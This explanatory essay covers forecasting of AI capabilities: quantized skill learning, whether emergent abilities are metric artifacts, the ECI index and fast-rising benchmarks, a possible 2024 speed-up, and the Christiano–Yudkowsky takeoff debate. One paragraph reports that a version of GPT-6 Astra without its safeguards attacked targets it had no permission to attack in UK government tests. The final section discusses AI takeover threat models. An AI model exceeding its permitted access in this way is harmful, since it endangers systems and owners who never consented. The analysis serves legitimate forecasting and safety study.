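After the first few, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the remainder to about a tenth. Each quantum is still learned all at once, but the 101st removes only about 1% of what is left, too little to notice in the average. In the 100-ability example, the total was smooth because the abilities arrived at random times and the jumps averaged out. Here the weights are very unequal, but the total still looks smooth after the first few quanta because the largest steps come first and every later one is smaller.

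To turn this into a law about network size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so a network ten times larger can learn ten times as many quanta. Adding data helps less than adding parameters if a network needs to see a minimum number of examples of each quantum, because later quanta are rarer. With α at 1, learning ten times as many quanta would then take a hundred times as much data.

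Researchers tested whether sudden improvements on many subtasks can produce a smooth average, using an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Every subtask used different positions, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. This shows that sudden drops can average out to a smooth curve, but only for data that the researchers had built to suit the idea.

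The evidence from real language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens of text. For the six smaller models, average loss followed a power law in which doubling the size cut the loss by about 6%. The largest model didn't fit the curve. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, but more often it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that this is because most tokens depend on several quanta at once. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because one quantum can account for a sudden drop and many can account for a gradual improvement.

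*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model's predictions with published results and finds that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes a rival "domino" model that fits the fall during training better in some cases, but it doesn't claim that this model fully describes how networks improve.

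The order in which networks learn skills also matters for forecasts. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues, who found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If several skills depend on one missing component, they may all become possible soon after the network learns it, like the abilities that arrived in groups of ten. The same paper cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that did not show in the average.

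### When the score jumps and the ability does not

The opposite mistake is to infer a sudden change in a model from a sudden change in its score. Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which small language models did badly and larger ones abruptly did well, and called these "emergent abilities". In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks.

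Long tasks can produce such jumps. As in the earlier example of a ten-step assignment, suppose that a model must get every step right and that its mistakes are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 48% | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 66% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount each time, but success on the 50-step task rises by 2 points, then 10, then about 47. Someone who saw only the 50-step column might think the last model had acquired a new ability.

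A pass mark can also make a smooth change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size. If a benchmark records only whether the score is above some threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one size.

Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted the earlier results with continuous measures, which give credit for being nearly right, and mostly found smooth curves. They accepted that some real jumps might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

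Some jumps still matter under their explanation. An employer who needs all 50 steps done correctly gets little from a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time and a lot from one that succeeds 60% of the time, and that change in usefulness may be quick. But a forecaster who had tracked accuracy per step could have seen it coming.

Later researchers found emergent abilities that don't disappear when the measure is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at many points during training on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one of them MMLU. They recorded accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the truth. All three began to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain level.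 *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to define an emergent ability as one that models with lower loss have and models with higher loss lack. Such a threshold doesn't imply a sudden jump, because a score can stay flat until the loss reaches the threshold and then rise gradually.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes that the jumps disappear, citing arithmetic and translation tasks that show breaks even on continuous measures. It objects to the rule that Schaeffer and his colleagues used to count emergent abilities across a large collection of tasks. Under that rule, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as an emergent ability, though most people would call the last step a jump.

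Luck in training can also produce two distinct outcomes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as a network's starting values, and tested them on numbers of unfamiliar lengths. The results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of each model's worst error in place of all-or-nothing marking. If larger models are simply more likely to end up in the better cluster, the average over many training runs will rise smoothly with size, but a company that trains one very large model will get one outcome or the other.

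*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a small model produced, changed suddenly and at the same time during training. These are changes in a small model's output, so they are weak evidence about useful abilities in large models.

Some apparent abilities may be several abilities combined. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some break down into memory, knowledge of language and working out a task from examples in the prompt. Schaeffer and his colleagues seem to be right about many of the best-known jumps, but not all. A sudden rise in a score is a reason to look at finer measurements before deciding what happened inside the model.

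### A steady index and its faster parts

The best score on the ECI has risen at a steady pace. Epoch estimates that it rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, and about 14 a year from September 2024 to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year.

Ho and colleagues made a similar forecast in late 2025 by drawing a straight line through the scores of the best models to date and extending it to October 2028. Converted to the public index, their line passes through roughly 164 in September 2026, slightly below Astra's score. They warned that such a forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend, which could break if computing power grew more slowly or if AI systems helped with AI research.

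Scores on individual tests rose much faster over the same period. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, when Astra was tested with ARC Prize's standard software. Ho and colleagues singled out FrontierMath Tier 4 as one of the hardest benchmarks in their data. The best score on it was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and by September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

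Scores on a single test can rise quickly while general ability improves steadily, because each test covers only a limited range of ability. Results on OTIS Mock AIME, for example, rose by 62 percentage points over just 11 points of the ECI. The best models gain 15 ECI points a year, so they gain 11 in about nine months. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took six months, which is faster but not by enough to show that the index missed a leap in general ability.

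The extra speed has at least two possible explanations. The skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests may have improved faster than others, or its tasks may be so similar in difficulty that a small general improvement solves most of them. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmarks saturating in quick succession don't prove an acceleration, because nobody knows in advance how steeply scores on each one rise with capability. In a plain average of 50 tests, a 62-point gain on one adds only about 1.2 points to the total, so the month would look ordinary under either explanation.

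Cybersecurity may be a clearer case of one ability improving faster than the general trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that models were outperforming the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In a later test, described in The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards attacked targets it had no permission to attack. It completed the simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on a model's willingness to break rules as well as its skill, so the difference doesn't establish a nearly fivefold gain in ability. A security agency would still want to know about it, but a forecaster who watched only the ECI would have seen the usual rise of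 14 to 16 points a year.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A smooth index can still change slope, and Epoch AI treats such a change in the ECI as a sign of faster or slower progress. It estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

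That figure resembles a result from Ho and colleagues, who designed a method to detect accelerations. They fit two straight lines that meet at a break to the models that were the best when they were released. The date of the break and both slopes are estimated from the data. They count it as an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. In the real data, the estimated break was in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the public index. The ratio was 1.95, just short of their threshold.

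The researchers tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. In the simulation, the models' rate of progress suddenly doubled while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. With moderate noise in the scores, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which increased about fourfold when noise rose from half the normal level to four times that level. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

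Epoch AI's summary of the research describes this as a possible early warning signal. But the paper also reports that the method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such situations, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

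Two other facts support a real speed-up in 2024. METR's time horizons seem to have started growing 1.75 times as fast that year, doubling every four months instead of every seven. The arrival of reasoning models is also a plausible cause. A straight line fitted to the data in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's results, and every model that set a new record after that September was a reasoning model. However, the estimated break came several months before the first reasoning model.

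The main objection is that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply and favour reasoning models, so the index may exaggerate the recent gains.

METR's figures may have a similar flaw, in which case they are not independent confirmation. Its tasks include software tasks that take people seconds, followed by much longer ones. The trend bends at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start to make progress on the long ones. Long tasks magnify small gains in accuracy, as in the 50-step example, so steady progress could look faster once models reached them.

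Epoch also looked for the bend in other data and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark that covers a wide range of ability. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, though one benchmark is weak evidence. Progress probably sped up somewhat in 2024, since reasoning models were a real technical advance, but it is much less certain that the rate nearly doubled. The rate has been 14 to 16 points since then, with no clear second acceleration.

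### Whether a smooth past rules out a sudden future

The largest disagreement about smooth totals is about what happens when AI systems become able to transform the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, debated this at length online in September 2021.

Christiano expects a fast but visible build-up, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He later put the chance that this won't happen at about 30%. Yudkowsky thinks world GDP may well stay on trend until an AI system takes over and ends the world as we know it. He expects laws and bureaucracy to keep early AI out of much of the economy, so GDP would be a poor guide to how close the takeover was. Wentworth reached the same conclusion about GDP through a different argument.

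Christiano's best argument is about incentives. If a system that could take over the world were possible, a slightly weaker one would have been possible a little earlier, and it would already have been very valuable. Somebody would have built it for the money, and somebody else would have built a still weaker one before that. Large jumps happen mostly in fields that few people have worked on. He thinks AlphaGo's leap in go came partly from a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Companies will spend so much on advanced AI that few easy gains will be left for one project to find.

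He applies this to new methods too. A new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces but improves faster, so people can see it catching up before it overtakes. AI systems that help with AI research should follow the same pattern, first doubling the whole field's speed over a year, then over six months, then over three.

Yudkowsky replies that gradual changes in a design can have abrupt effects. His best example is a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times the size of the last, a difference of only 0.2%, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold, as the mutualism equation does when abilities help one another strongly enough.

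Yudkowsky also cites human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but they didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of an AI system useful. Yudkowsky thinks this misses his point that a small addition to a brain made abilities possible in many areas at once. He adds that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had a tenth of its transactions.

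Part of their disagreement is about what to average. Progress jumps more in narrower fields. One participant in a later discussion suggested that the Manhattan Project might look like a small jump in an average over all military technology, even though its own part of the field had an enormous effect. This is Gabaix's problem again, but here a part's weight in an index can also be very different from its effect on the world. The ability to design a better AI system without human help might be worth one point in an index of 100 abilities, so the index would show an ordinary month when it arrived, however large its later effects.

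A smooth record therefore suggests that no single advance so far has improved a large share of the tested abilities at once, which makes such an advance somewhat less likely next year. It is very weak evidence against a sudden jump in an ability that has little or no weight in the index, even if that ability has large consequences. Christiano also argues from incentives. That argument is strongest for abilities that customers already pay for, because companies have a reason to sell every intermediate version. It is weaker for abilities that nobody can sell until they are complete, or that developers keep to themselves.

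Yudkowsky's position has a different weakness, which is that it allows almost anything to happen before the final jump. When Christiano pressed him for predictions about Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano expected its value to start small and grow steadily. Coding assistants have since improved version by version, much as Christiano predicted, but this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's position.

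The results from 2026 don't settle the matter either. ARC-AGI-3 scores passed through the middle of the range, as Christiano would expect, but only six weeks separated Opus 5's 30% from Astra's 63%. If a dangerous ability followed the same path, a weaker version would appear first, and governments would have about six weeks to notice it and respond.
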